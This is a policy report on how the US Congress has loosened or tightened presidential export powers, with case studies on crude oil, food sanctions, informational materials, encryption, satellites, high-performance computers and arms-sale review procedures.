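Congress passed the package on 18 December 2015 as part of a $1.8 trillion spending and tax bill. The House voted 316 to 113 and the Senate 65 to 33, according to Business Recorder's *Congress kills US oil export ban, boosts solar, wind power* (2015). The Senate total was one vote short of two-thirds, so a veto by Obama might have stood. But a veto would also have blocked the renewable credits and government funding, and he signed the bill the same day.

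The new law repealed section 103 and declared that "no official of the Federal Government shall impose or enforce any restriction" on crude exports. It then gave much of the power back. A savings clause preserves the president's authority to prohibit exports under the Constitution, IEEPA and several other laws. Barton's bill had contained a similar clause, but the final text added three situations in which the president can restrict crude exports for up to a year:

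- the president declares a national emergency;
- the restriction applies to particular countries, people or organisations as part of national security sanctions; or
- the Commerce Department finds that exports have caused lasting shortages or prices well above world levels, and that these have cost or will probably cost American jobs.

Under the text in the U.S. Code, the president can renew only a restriction based on an emergency, but can renew it any number of times. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the chain of causes in the Commerce test could be easily proved, so a president who wants to stop exports would almost certainly declare an emergency. Before 2015 an exporter needed an exemption from the ban, whereas since then the president has had to take a public step to stop the exporter and repeat it every year.

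The 2026 war with Iran tested this arrangement. Blockages in the Strait of Hormuz made the United States the world's largest crude exporter, and American fuel prices became a political problem. In May President Trump said of export curbs, "We don't need them" (Bloomberg, *Trump Rejects Need for Curbs on Oil Exports After Trade Surge*, 2026). In June Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to ban exports of crude, gasoline and diesel until the fighting ended and the strait reopened. *‘All hands on deck’* (Lefebvre and Bikales, 2026) describes how oil executives and White House officials worked together in August to prevent any curbs. On 22 September Trump nevertheless backed a ban on diesel exports (Walker, *Trump backs ban on diesel exports*, 2026). Ten days later he said he would not authorise one (Reuters, *Trump*, 2026).

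The 2015 law does not stop a president from restricting exports of refined fuels, because its prohibition covers only crude oil. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Why Restricting US Oil Exports Would Backfire* points out that a president could use IEEPA to do so. It also argues that refiners who lost their foreign customers would cut production and push prices up. By 2025 the United States was exporting about 4 million barrels of crude a day, more than ten times the 2014 figure, so a ban on crude exports would also hurt a much larger industry than the one that won repeal. That industry has probably done more to protect exports than the wording of the law has.

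### Food and medicine

In January 1980 President Carter blocked the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain to the Soviet Union because of its invasion of Afghanistan, but allowed the 8 million tonnes that a 1975 agreement guaranteed. The Soviet government replaced much of the blocked grain with purchases from Argentina and other suppliers, and American farmers complained that they were paying for a foreign policy gesture. Ronald Reagan campaigned against the embargo and ended it in April 1981.

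Congress could have cancelled many curbs on farm exports under the 1979 export act, which gave the two chambers 30 days to do so by legislative veto. It did not vote down Carter's embargo. Over the next five years, however, it made such embargoes harder to impose:

- The farm law of 1981 required the government to compensate farmers if an embargo singled out agricultural goods and the target country had been a significant buyer.
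- The Futures Trading Act of 1982 protected existing contracts for delivery within 270 days, unless the president had declared a national emergency or Congress had declared war.
- The 1985 amendments to the export act ended most foreign policy controls on farm goods after 60 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving them.

Under the 1985 rule, an embargo lapsed if Congress did nothing, so Congress could still end one despite *Chadha*. But the rule did not apply when the president cut off all exports to a country, and it limited only the powers in the export act. Reagan used IEEPA for his 1985 trade embargo on Nicaragua. The emergency declaration that IEEPA requires would also have removed the protection for contracts.

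The Congressional Research Service's *Exempting Food and Agriculture Products from U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2003) explains that farm groups tried again in the late 1990s, when exports and crop prices were falling. They wanted to exempt food from sanctions altogether. President Clinton granted part of their request in 1999 by allowing sales of food and medicine to Iran, Libya and Sudan. In August of that year, 70 senators voted to keep considering an amendment by John Ashcroft, a Missouri Republican, that would have required congressional approval for new food embargoes. House Republican leaders kept it out of the final spending bill, mainly because it would have opened trade with Cuba.

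The Trade Sanctions Reform and Export Enhancement Act of 2000 was largely a compromise among Republicans. George Nethercutt, who represented a wheat-growing district in Washington State, accepted terms that Cuban American members from Florida could tolerate. Farmers could sell food to Cuba, but American banks could not finance the sales, and Congress wrote the ban on tourist travel there into law. The act passed as part of the annual agriculture spending bill.

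The act bars the president from imposing a new unilateral sanction on food or medicine unless the president sends Congress a report at least 60 days beforehand and Congress enacts a joint resolution approving the report. The U.S. Code prescribes the resolution's wording, which states only that Congress approves the report. An approved sanction ends after two years unless the president and Congress repeat the process.

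This was a much tighter limit than the 1985 rule. The act applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a president can't avoid it by using IEEPA instead. Congress made exceptions for wars, for hostilities that are under way or clearly imminent, and for any item on a munitions or dual-use control list. The requirement also doesn't cover sanctions that other countries agree to match under an international arrangement. These are real gaps, but a president can't use any of them merely by declaring an emergency.

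Sales to Cuba and to governments on the list of state sponsors of terrorism still needed one-year licences. The executive also kept the power to interpret the Cuban payment rules. The act required payment in cash in advance or through a bank in a third country, and in 2005 the Treasury decided that "in advance" meant before the goods left an American port. Exporters had been collecting payment after shipment but before delivery. The House voted in June 2006 to block the Treasury's rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exempting Food and Agriculture Products from U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2006). Negotiators had dropped the same language from a spending bill the year before, after President Bush threatened a veto.

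The farm exemption may also have made general reform of export law harder, because farm groups already had their own law. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2003 that these groups had taken an interest in earlier attempts to renew the Export Administration Act but were not active in the latest one.

### Information

Until 1988 the government could use its embargo powers to stop books, films and records. Customs officers seized publications arriving from Cuba and Vietnam, and the Treasury treated them much like any other goods from an enemy country. Howard Berman, a Democrat from Los Angeles, wrote an amendment to end this, and Congress included it in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988. Publishers and civil liberties groups wanted the amendment, and the American Bar Association had taken the position that the government should not block imports of ideas that the First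 Amendment protects.

The Berman amendment removed the president's authority under IEEPA and the Trading with the Enemy Act to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" trade in publications, films, posters, records, photographs, tapes and "other informational materials". It did not change the export statutes. Material controlled for national security under the Export Administration Act and anything covered by the espionage laws remained subject to the president's emergency powers.

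The Treasury read the amendment narrowly, and courts disagreed about whether that reading was correct. In 1989 a federal court in Miami held that paintings were informational materials even though the statute did not list them, and it ordered the return of paintings that customs officers had seized from Ramón Cernuda, a collector of Cuban art. In 1990 a court in New York ruled against the television network ABC, which wanted to pay Cuba for the right to broadcast the Pan American Games from Havana. The court accepted the Treasury's view that the amendment protected physical objects but not a live broadcast.

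Congress rejected that distinction in 1994 in a law that authorised the State Department's budget. It extended the protection to "information or informational materials" whatever their format or means of transmission, and added compact discs, artworks and news wire feeds to the list of examples. It also widened the exception to include foreign policy controls that serve to limit the spread of weapons or fight terrorism.

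The Treasury still maintained that the protection covered only finished works, and in 2003 it told American publishers that editing a manuscript from Iran could be a service that needed a licence. Publishers and the Iranian lawyer Shirin Ebadi sued in 2004. That December, the Treasury issued a general licence for most publishing work without conceding that the protection covered it. The protection also obstructed the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020, and Congress responded with a separate law on the app in 2024.

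### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the State Department controlled most of it as a munition under the AECA, on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Software companies could usually get approval to export mass-market products only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits.

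Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 56-bit key, the length in the American government's own standard, therefore has

$$\frac{2^{56}}{2^{40}} = 2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Companies complained that foreign customers would not buy products this weak.

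Maria Cantwell, a Democrat whose district included Microsoft's headquarters, introduced the first bill in November 1993. It would have moved control of mass-market encryption exports to the Commerce Department and freed most of them from licensing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee added her proposal to a general export bill, but the Intelligence Committee took it out. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Cantwell, offering to work with industry on alternatives, and she stopped pressing for a vote.

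Several broader bills followed in 1996. That autumn the administration offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build systems that would let the government recover keys. President Clinton also moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department by executive order. The order stated that exports could harm national security even where foreign companies sold comparable products, rejecting industry's most common argument.

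The leading House bill was the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, by Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat. In 1997 five committees produced conflicting versions. The Judiciary Committee kept the bill's looser export rules, the National Security Committee replaced them with stricter ones, and the Intelligence Committee added controls on encryption inside the United States. The bill never reached the floor. A new version in 1999 had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House but 32 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto if every member voted. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees again rewrote it to keep strong controls.

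On 16 September 1999, before the House could vote, the administration announced that it would drop most of the limits on encryption exports. Under the rule that took effect in January 2000, companies could export encryption of any key length to most private customers after a single technical review. They could also export widely sold products to foreign governments. Embargoes remained on seven countries. Goodlatte and his allies put their bill aside, so Congress did not remove any authority. The Congressional Research Service still counted encryption among the disputed exports in 2010, and BIS still regulates it.

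**How much did the bills matter?** A lawsuit, rather than the bills, may explain why the government loosened its encryption export rules in 2000. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had sued for the right to publish the source code (the text that programmers write) of an encryption program. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him, two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. But the decision protected source code, while software companies mostly sold finished programs. The full court also agreed on 30 September to rehear the case, which withdrew the ruling. The lawsuit probably explains why the 2000 rule let people post public source code online with little more than a notice to the government, but it does much less to explain why the rule freed commercial products.

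Foreign supply better explains the direction of the change. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in June 1999, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. Yet industry had published similar lists for years, and the administration had dismissed them in its 1996 order. Foreign competition steadily increased the old policy's drawbacks, but it doesn't explain why the policy ended when it did.

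The bills explain the timing better. Gore's letter came while Cantwell's proposal was before the House, the 1996 offer followed a year of hearings, and the 1999 announcement came when a majority of the House had cosponsored a bill. The administration was also losing allies. John McCain, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, sponsored a bill to encourage key recovery in 1997 and one to loosen exports in 1999. But Gore was about to run for president and wanted support from technology companies, which could have produced the same result without any bill. Most likely, foreign supply and cheaper code-breaking made some loosening inevitable, and the bills made it happen sooner and go further.

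### Comparing the four cases

| | Private interest | Regional spread | Trade between factions | Perceived security cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | Large; producers in favour, some refiners against | Oil states, with wind states joining through the tax credits | Oil exports for renewable energy credits | Low |
| Food and medicine | Large; farm groups and agribusiness | Farm states across the country | Food sales for tighter Cuban finance and travel rules | Low, except for sponsors of terrorism |
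| Information | Small; publishers and artists | Little regional pattern | None of note | Low after Congress excluded controlled technology |
| Encryption | Large; software and computer companies | Companies in a few states, sponsors in many | None | High |

Money alone does not explain the results. The Berman amendment passed with little money behind it, while some of the fastest-growing companies in the country could not get an encryption bill to the House floor. Geography helped the farm lobby, because almost every state has farmers and thinly populated farm states get the same two Senate votes as California. Geography explains less about encryption, where reform also had sponsors from all over the country.

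Perceived security risk fits the pattern best. It was hard to argue that wheat, novels or shale oil would strengthen an enemy's armed forces, and where members worried about a particular buyer, they wrote an exception. The NSA and the FBI argued that strong encryption would deprive them of intelligence and evidence, and the armed services and intelligence committees backed them. Low perceived risk also made trades possible, since a Democrat could accept oil exports in return for solar credits without voters accusing her of selling out national security. With only four cases, though, it is hard to separate the effect of perceived risk from the lack of a spending bill that could have carried encryption reform into law.

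A company that wants to export advanced AI chips is most like the software companies of the 1990s. It has a lot of money at stake, but its goods have obvious military uses and the security committees are watching. The H200 rule of January 2026 suggests that it has good reason to lobby the executive first. A concession from the executive can last. BIS could have tightened the encryption rule without a vote in Congress at any time since 2000, but it has kept the core of the rule, and banks, shops and phone makers around the world have since come to depend on strong encryption.

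## When has Congress imposed stricter export limits than the president wanted?

In the late 1990s Congress twice used the annual defence bill to tighten export controls that President Clinton had loosened. A 1997 law required companies to notify the government before selling powerful computers to China, Russia and dozens of other countries. A 1998 law moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's stricter munitions list. The satellite law stayed in force for more than 14 years. The computer law also stayed in force, but it let the president raise the performance threshold at which it applied, and that threshold rose 95-fold in little more than four years.

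### Two failed launches

President Reagan agreed in 1988 to let Chinese rockets launch American-made satellites. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress barred such launches unless the president waived the ban in the national interest. Security officials worried more about the rockets than the satellites, because China's Long March launchers share boosters with its intercontinental missiles. Of the 11 categories of technology the CIA compared, six were the same in rockets and missiles, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

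Two Long March rockets carrying American-built satellites exploded, the first in January 1995 with a Hughes satellite and the second in February 1996 with a Loral satellite. After the second failure, insurers wanted outside confirmation that China had found the fault. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, a committee led by a Loral engineer met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing. The committee agreed with their finding that a bad solder joint had disabled the guidance system, and gave them its report before consulting the State Department. Loral maintained that no sensitive information had been transferred. A classified Defense Department study reportedly concluded in 1997 that Loral and Hughes had significantly improved China's missile guidance, while CIA analysts found no proliferation concern.

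The affair became a scandal in April 1998, when the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. In February 1998 Clinton had approved another Loral launch, although the Justice Department had warned that this could damage a prosecution. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that the donations had corruptly influenced Clinton. Loral settled civil charges for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing together settled for $32 million in 2003.

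Critics in Congress blamed the leaks on Clinton's 1996 decision to move the licensing of commercial satellites from State to Commerce. The Loral case gave them little support, because Loral's committee did its work before Commerce took over. The Hughes case gave them more, because Commerce had licensed that satellite under earlier rules, and one of its licensing officers, without consulting State or Defense, let Hughes's report on the 1995 explosion go to China.

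### The return to the munitions list

The House first wanted to ban all satellite exports to China, and Commerce officials warned of a veto. House and Senate negotiators then weakened the bill, according to Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*. They replaced the ban with a requirement that the president certify, 15 days before any export of missile technology to China, that the export would not harm American launch companies or measurably improve Chinese missiles or rockets. The bill still transferred control over satellite exports to the State Department.

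Clinton signed the bill on 17 October 1998. In *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act*, Clinton (1998) said he was "strongly opposed" to the transfer and urged Congress to cancel it before it took effect the following March, but Congress did not. A veto would have put at risk the bill's $1.9 billion for peacekeeping in Bosnia and its repeal of a landmine moratorium, both of which he wanted.

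The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* made the transfer in one sentence, which applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law" to every satellite on Commerce's list, whatever the destination. For launches outside NATO and other major allies, the Defense Department also had to monitor every stage at the company's expense. If a launch failed, Americans needed a State Department licence to take part in the investigation, a requirement that addressed what Hughes and Loral had done.

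Presidents can usually take an item off the munitions list themselves after notifying Congress, but FlightGlobal noted that satellites were an exception. Clinton and his successors therefore could not return satellites to Commerce when companies complained about delays. Commerce had 90 days to decide an application and considered economic interests, while State had no deadline and fewer staff, and looked mainly at security and foreign policy.

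Congress tried to fix the delays within about a year. A law of November 1999 required the State Department to speed up satellite licences for NATO and other major allies and authorised $9 million a year for two years for the licensing office, according to the text reprinted by CustomsMobile, a customs-law website. But Congress did not restore the president's power to choose which department licensed satellites, and the defence act it had passed a month earlier added more security conditions for foreign launches.

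### How much business did the law cost?

The American share of the world satellite market fell soon after the law took effect, and the industry blamed the law. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) quoted a trade group's estimate that the share had dropped from 75 to 45 percent in less than two years. A 2007 study by the Air Force and the Commerce Department found a smaller fall, from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05.

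To take advantage of the American limits, the French manufacturer Alcatel offered a satellite it called "ITAR-free", meaning that it contained no parts covered by the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent in 2004, according to The Space Review. American component makers may have suffered too. The Congressional Research Service noted reports that purchasing managers at Daimler Chrysler Aerospace had orders to depend less on American parts because of licensing delays.

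Estimates of lost sales vary widely. The 2007 study, which surveyed space companies, put them at $2.35 billion between 2003 and 2006, or about $590 million a year. An industry association estimated $21 billion in lost satellite manufacturing revenue from 1999 to 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year, according to Breaking Defense. Most of this evidence came from companies that disliked the law and had reason to blame lost contracts on it.

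Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that these accounts overstate the law's effect. The paper's best point is that the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. If the trade group counted this way in 2000, its figure mostly reflected orders placed before the law existed. The first "ITAR-free" satellite did not launch until April 2005. By 2009 the American share was returning to its earlier level, and in 2013 it reached 69 percent with the law still in force.

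The timing does not fully rule out the law as a cause, though. Launches in 2002–05 would reflect orders from roughly 1999 to 2002, the law's first years. Those years also included the telecommunications crash, in which the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. A fall in orders everywhere would not by itself lower the American share, but the crash could have lowered it if American manufacturers depended more than their competitors on the customers that failed. Via Satellite (2000) had already suggested that it might be impossible to say exactly how much of the decline the controls caused.

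The law most likely lost American companies some sales, especially to customers who wanted Chinese launches, without driving the companies out of the market for good. William Reinsch, who had run export controls at Commerce under Clinton, called the lost market share "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), but according to Hoffner's figures, it had begun to return at least two years earlier.

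### What allowed the reversal

President Obama signed the reversal on 2 January 2013, just over 14 years after Clinton signed the transfer. When the new rules took effect in November 2014, commercial satellites had been back on the munitions list for more than 15 years.

Congress had started by telling the Defense and State Departments, in the defence act for fiscal 2010, to assess the risks of taking satellites off the list. Their report, *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), took more than two years and cost the Defense Department about $876,000. The departments also submitted draft rules for controlling satellites if they were taken off the list, so members could see what would replace the old system.

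The 2013 law let the president move satellites back to Commerce's list, but the text in the U.S. Code required him to determine first that the move was in the interest of national security. Inside Defense's *Satellite Controls* reported that Congress barred exports of these satellites to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. Congress also barred launching them in those countries or on those governments' rockets. The president can waive these bans case by case after giving several committees 30 days' notice. Congress also kept the 1998 launch-monitoring rules. An American manufacturer could now sell a satellite to a French operator more easily, but the operator still could not launch it from China without a waiver.

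The bar on China was probably the main reason the reversal was possible. In 2010 Mike Gold, an executive at the space company Bigelow Aerospace, said that reformers would have to "completely take China off the table". Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary of commerce who worked on the reform, later confirmed that Congress had insisted on keeping the embargo. The law thus addressed the concern behind the 1998 transfer while making it easier for the industry to sell to its other customers.

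Exporters were also no longer the only ones arguing for change, which helped. Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained in 2010 that European manufacturers were using the American rules to attract customers, scientists and engineers. Hoffner partly credits shrinking defence budgets, which made commercial sales more important to the space industry. That explanation is weaker because the steep cuts Hoffner cites came in 2013, after Obama had signed the law, although members of Congress may have expected them.

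### A computer threshold that the president could raise

The 1997 computer law gave the president more discretion. In January 1996 the Clinton administration had sorted countries into four tiers and set a different limit for each, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Tier 3 contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Companies could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there without a licence, but only up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers.

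The policy depended on knowing who the buyer was. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) describes two failures. The Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers by evading American licensing rules. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha and was returned to the United States in November 1997.

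Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 1998 by requiring exporters to notify Commerce before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, though it did not ban any sale. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The government also had to check these computers after delivery.

The president could raise the 2,000 level, but the new level took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it. The report had to cover whether foreign companies sold comparable machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. As with other review periods, the change went ahead unless Congress passed a law to block it.

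The wait applied only to the notice level, and the president could raise the licence threshold immediately. For 1996 and later, the licence column below gives the threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3. The separate military threshold ended in 2000.

| Change announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Notice needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | None |
| 1994 | 1,500 | None |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | None |
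| 1997 (defence act) | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 from early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 from February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 from March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 from March 2002 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), from the Government Accountability Office, counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise over eight years. If the threshold had grown at a constant rate from 195 to 190,000 over those 96 months, its doubling time would have been

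$$96 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(190{,}000/195)} \approx 9.7 \text{ months}.$$

The civilian threshold rose fastest after Congress had required the president to justify each increase. It less than doubled between January 1996 and July 1999, then rose more than 15-fold over the next 30 months, doubling about every eight months.

In October 2000, Congress sped up later increases by cutting the wait from 180 days to 60 in another defence act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) shows that the 28,000 notice level, announced under the old rule, took effect on 26 February 2001 after the full 180 days. Clinton had meanwhile reported a further increase under the new rule, so 85,000 replaced it 22 days later, on 20 March.

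### Why Congress accepted the higher numbers

Any fixed performance threshold would soon have covered ordinary computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the original notice level. If Congress had frozen that level, officials would have had to review sales of office computers and then visit the buyers. They were already behind on these visits in January 2002, when a Commerce official testified that about 700 were outstanding and that China had refused access to some advanced computers.

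Computer companies also argued that controls were becoming futile because buyers could link many cheap machines into a cluster. The State Department accepted this argument. The Defense Department was less sure, and concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was not comparable in capability to a single powerful machine.

The procedure also allowed members who supported an increase to let it take effect when the waiting period ended, without voting to sell computers to China.

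The required reports did little to restrain the president. The Bush administration justified the 190,000 level by predicting that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to it, would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers the administration had named and found that only Unisys was making such a server. The prediction had come from industry, and Commerce had not done a formal study of foreign supply. The administration also said little about the computers' military uses or what China and Russia could do with them. GAO had found similar faults in earlier reports. By the time it suggested that Congress consider requiring full compliance before the next change, the new level had been in effect for months.

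Congress refused to abandon the procedure altogether. In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending controls on these computers, but he kept them because the 1997 law required him to. The House rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 to 207. Many members had complained that the president's reports contained too little about national security, and a repeal would have ended the reports entirely.

In 2006 President Bush changed even the unit of measurement, replacing MTOPS with weighted teraflops, which count trillions of high-precision calculations per second and adjust for the type of processor. McLoughlin and Fergusson had thought the switch might need congressional approval because the law's reporting rules used MTOPS. Bush notified four committee chairmen on 3 February that the new notice level would be 0.75 weighted teraflops, and Commerce adopted the new measure in April.

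### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Congress also responded to a scandal in the 1980s by punishing foreign companies for breaking export controls. In 1987 Americans learned that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had supplied the Soviet Union with advanced milling equipment. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, the Western committee on export controls. The equipment could shape quieter propellers, which would make Soviet submarines harder to detect. Several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

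The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions, but Congress put them in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988. For three years, the act barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and barred their parent companies from federal contracts, with exceptions that included defence needs. The sanctions were set to expire without another act of Congress.

### Scandal, a defence bill and a named adversary

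Each of these laws followed a scandal that voters could easily understand. Concern about technology reaching China or the Soviet Union was much older but had not been enough to get such laws passed. In his signing statement, Clinton pointed out that Congress had repeatedly supported moving satellite export licensing to the Commerce Department before he did so in 1996. Two years later, members who defended that policy had to explain why American engineers had helped investigate a Chinese rocket failure.

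The defence bill then protected the computer and satellite provisions from a veto. The Toshiba sanctions passed in a trade bill, which was also a large package that the president was willing to sign for other reasons.

Concern about China won votes for the two defence laws, although both also affected exports to many other countries. The satellite transfer was a response to China, but it also slowed sales to Britain and Japan, and those delays gave the industry its best argument for repeal. In 2013 Congress resolved most of that complaint by easing the rules for other countries and writing the bar on China into law. It never made that distinction for computers, so when the notice level rose to 190,000 MTOPS, it rose for China along with the rest of tier 3.

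## Can Congress block individual exports it dislikes?

Under the computer law, a higher threshold took effect unless Congress passed another law to stop it. Congress has a similar power over individual arms sales. Since 1974, members have filed about 300 resolutions against particular sales, but none has blocked a sale. Committee leaders have had more influence through a confidential review before the formal one, but the Trump administration has repeatedly overridden their objections since 2025.

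### Notice and waiting periods

The AECA's review procedure covers American government sales to other governments and sales by companies that hold a State Department licence. Before completing a large sale of either kind, the president must notify the Speaker of the House and the foreign affairs committee of each chamber, and then wait. For most buyers, the wait is 30 days, and in 2024 the requirement applied to major defence equipment worth at least $14 million and other defence goods or services worth at least $50 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024). For NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, the wait is 15 days and the thresholds were $25 million and $100 million. The waiting period continues during a congressional recess.

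During the wait, Congress can prohibit the sale by joint resolution. The act makes it fairly easy to get a vote in the Senate. If the Foreign Relations Committee has not reported a resolution within ten days (five for government sales to NATO members and the five other allies), a senator who supports it can move to take it out of the committee. Debate is limited to one hour on the motion and ten hours on the resolution, so opponents cannot filibuster. The act gives House members no equivalent way to take a resolution out of the Foreign Affairs Committee, which is probably why most of the votes have been in the Senate.

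Congress can also stop or change a sale by passing ordinary legislation at any time before delivery. However, cancelling a signed contract could damage relations with the buyer and leave the American government owing money for breaking it.

### From simple majorities to two-thirds

Congress originally had a much stronger power. Under a 1974 law, the two chambers could stop a sale worth $25 million or more by passing a concurrent resolution within 20 days. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president, so simple majorities were enough. Congress extended the period to 30 days in 1976. After the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, Congress amended the act in February 1986 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

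The older procedure came closest to stopping a sale in 1981, when President Reagan proposed selling AWACS radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia. The House voted 301 to 111 to block the sale. Reagan then gave Congress written commitments about the sale, and the Senate rejected the resolution by 52 votes to 48. Opponents needed three more Senate votes to block the sale, but under the present procedure they would have needed 19 to override a veto. Their campaign still led Congress in 1985 to require the president to certify, before the aircraft were delivered, that the commitments had been met.

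### The emergency waiver

The president can skip the waiting period by telling Congress that an emergency requires an immediate sale "in the national security interests of the United States". He must send a detailed justification, but the act does not define an emergency. The State Department's Office of Inspector General found in its *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) that a 2019 declaration met the act's requirements, but it did not judge whether the Iranian threats used to justify the declaration amounted to an emergency. Congress can still pass a resolution after a waiver, though by then the government may have signed the contract.

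A foreign aid law also lets the president set aside the AECA for sales vital to American security, but unlike the emergency waiver, it has a limit of $750 million in cash sales a year.

Administrations have used the emergency waiver more often in recent years. Before 2019, they used it for sales to Israel, Kuwait, North Yemen and Saudi Arabia. Between April 2022 and May 2026, they used it at least nine times. The Biden administration used it three times for Ukraine and twice for Israel. In 2025, the Trump administration used it for about $4 billion of munitions for Israel, including more than 35,000 bombs of 2,000 pounds each, according to the Arms Control Association's *Rubio Bypasses Congress on Israel Arms Sale* (2025).

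Three more waivers followed during the 2026 war with Iran. On 6 March the administration approved more than 20,000 bombs for Israel. About two weeks later it approved a package for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Kuwait and Jordan. Estimates of its value range from $16.5 billion to the more than $23 billion reported in Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress*. In May the administration approved nearly $9 billion of sales to Israel and three Gulf states, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approves Nearly $9 Billion in Weapons Sales to Mideast States* (2026).

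The administration argued that the buyers were under attack and could not wait. That was reasonable for the part of the Israeli order that consisted of bombs already in American stocks. It was much weaker for most of the other weapons, because manufacturers had not made them yet, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane*. A 30-day review adds little to the wait for a missile that takes a year or more to build.

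### The record of the resolutions

The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counted 171 concurrent and 127 joint resolutions up to November 2024. These totals overstate how many separate attempts Congress made, because senators filed 61 of the resolutions on 7 September 1976 and another 22 in response to one emergency declaration in 2019. Most of the resolutions never left committee.

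Only one joint resolution on arms sales has become law. In 1985 the Senate voted 97 to 1 for a resolution on sales to Jordan, and the House agreed by voice vote. Reagan postponed a major sale until at least early 1986, so Congress delayed the sale but did not prohibit it.

Presidents vetoed the other five joint resolutions that passed both chambers. The tallies in this table come from that fact sheet and an earlier edition, the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022).

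| Year | Export | Senate vote to block | House vote to block | Senate vote to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Missiles for Saudi Arabia | 73–22 | 356–62 | 66–34 |
| 1989 | Fighter technology for Japan | Voice vote | 241–168 | 66–34 |
| 2019 | Guided bombs for Saudi Arabia and joint production there | 53–45 | 238–190 | 45–40 |
| 2019 | Guided bombs and technical support for the UAE | 51–45 | 238–190 | 45–39 |
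| 2019 | Technology for making bomb fuzes, for Saudi Arabia and Britain | 53–45 | 237–190 | 46–41 |

In April 1986 Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, and Stinger missiles with 200 launchers. Both chambers voted by more than two-thirds to block the sale. When Reagan vetoed the resolution on 21 May, he also told the Senate majority leader, Bob Dole, that he would drop the Stingers, the most controversial part. On 5 June the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto, and the sale of Sidewinders and Harpoons went ahead. At least seven senators who had voted to block the original sale must have voted to sustain the veto, so dropping the Stingers probably saved the rest of the sale.

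**The Gulf sales.** In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency and approved 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion. Many members of Congress objected because a Saudi-led coalition was killing civilians in Yemen with American bombs. Seven senators from both parties filed a resolution against each transfer. The Senate passed all 22, the House passed three of them, and President Trump vetoed those three. On 29 July the Senate failed to override the vetoes, falling 11 or 12 votes short of two-thirds of the senators voting each time, and Trump made no concession comparable to Reagan's.

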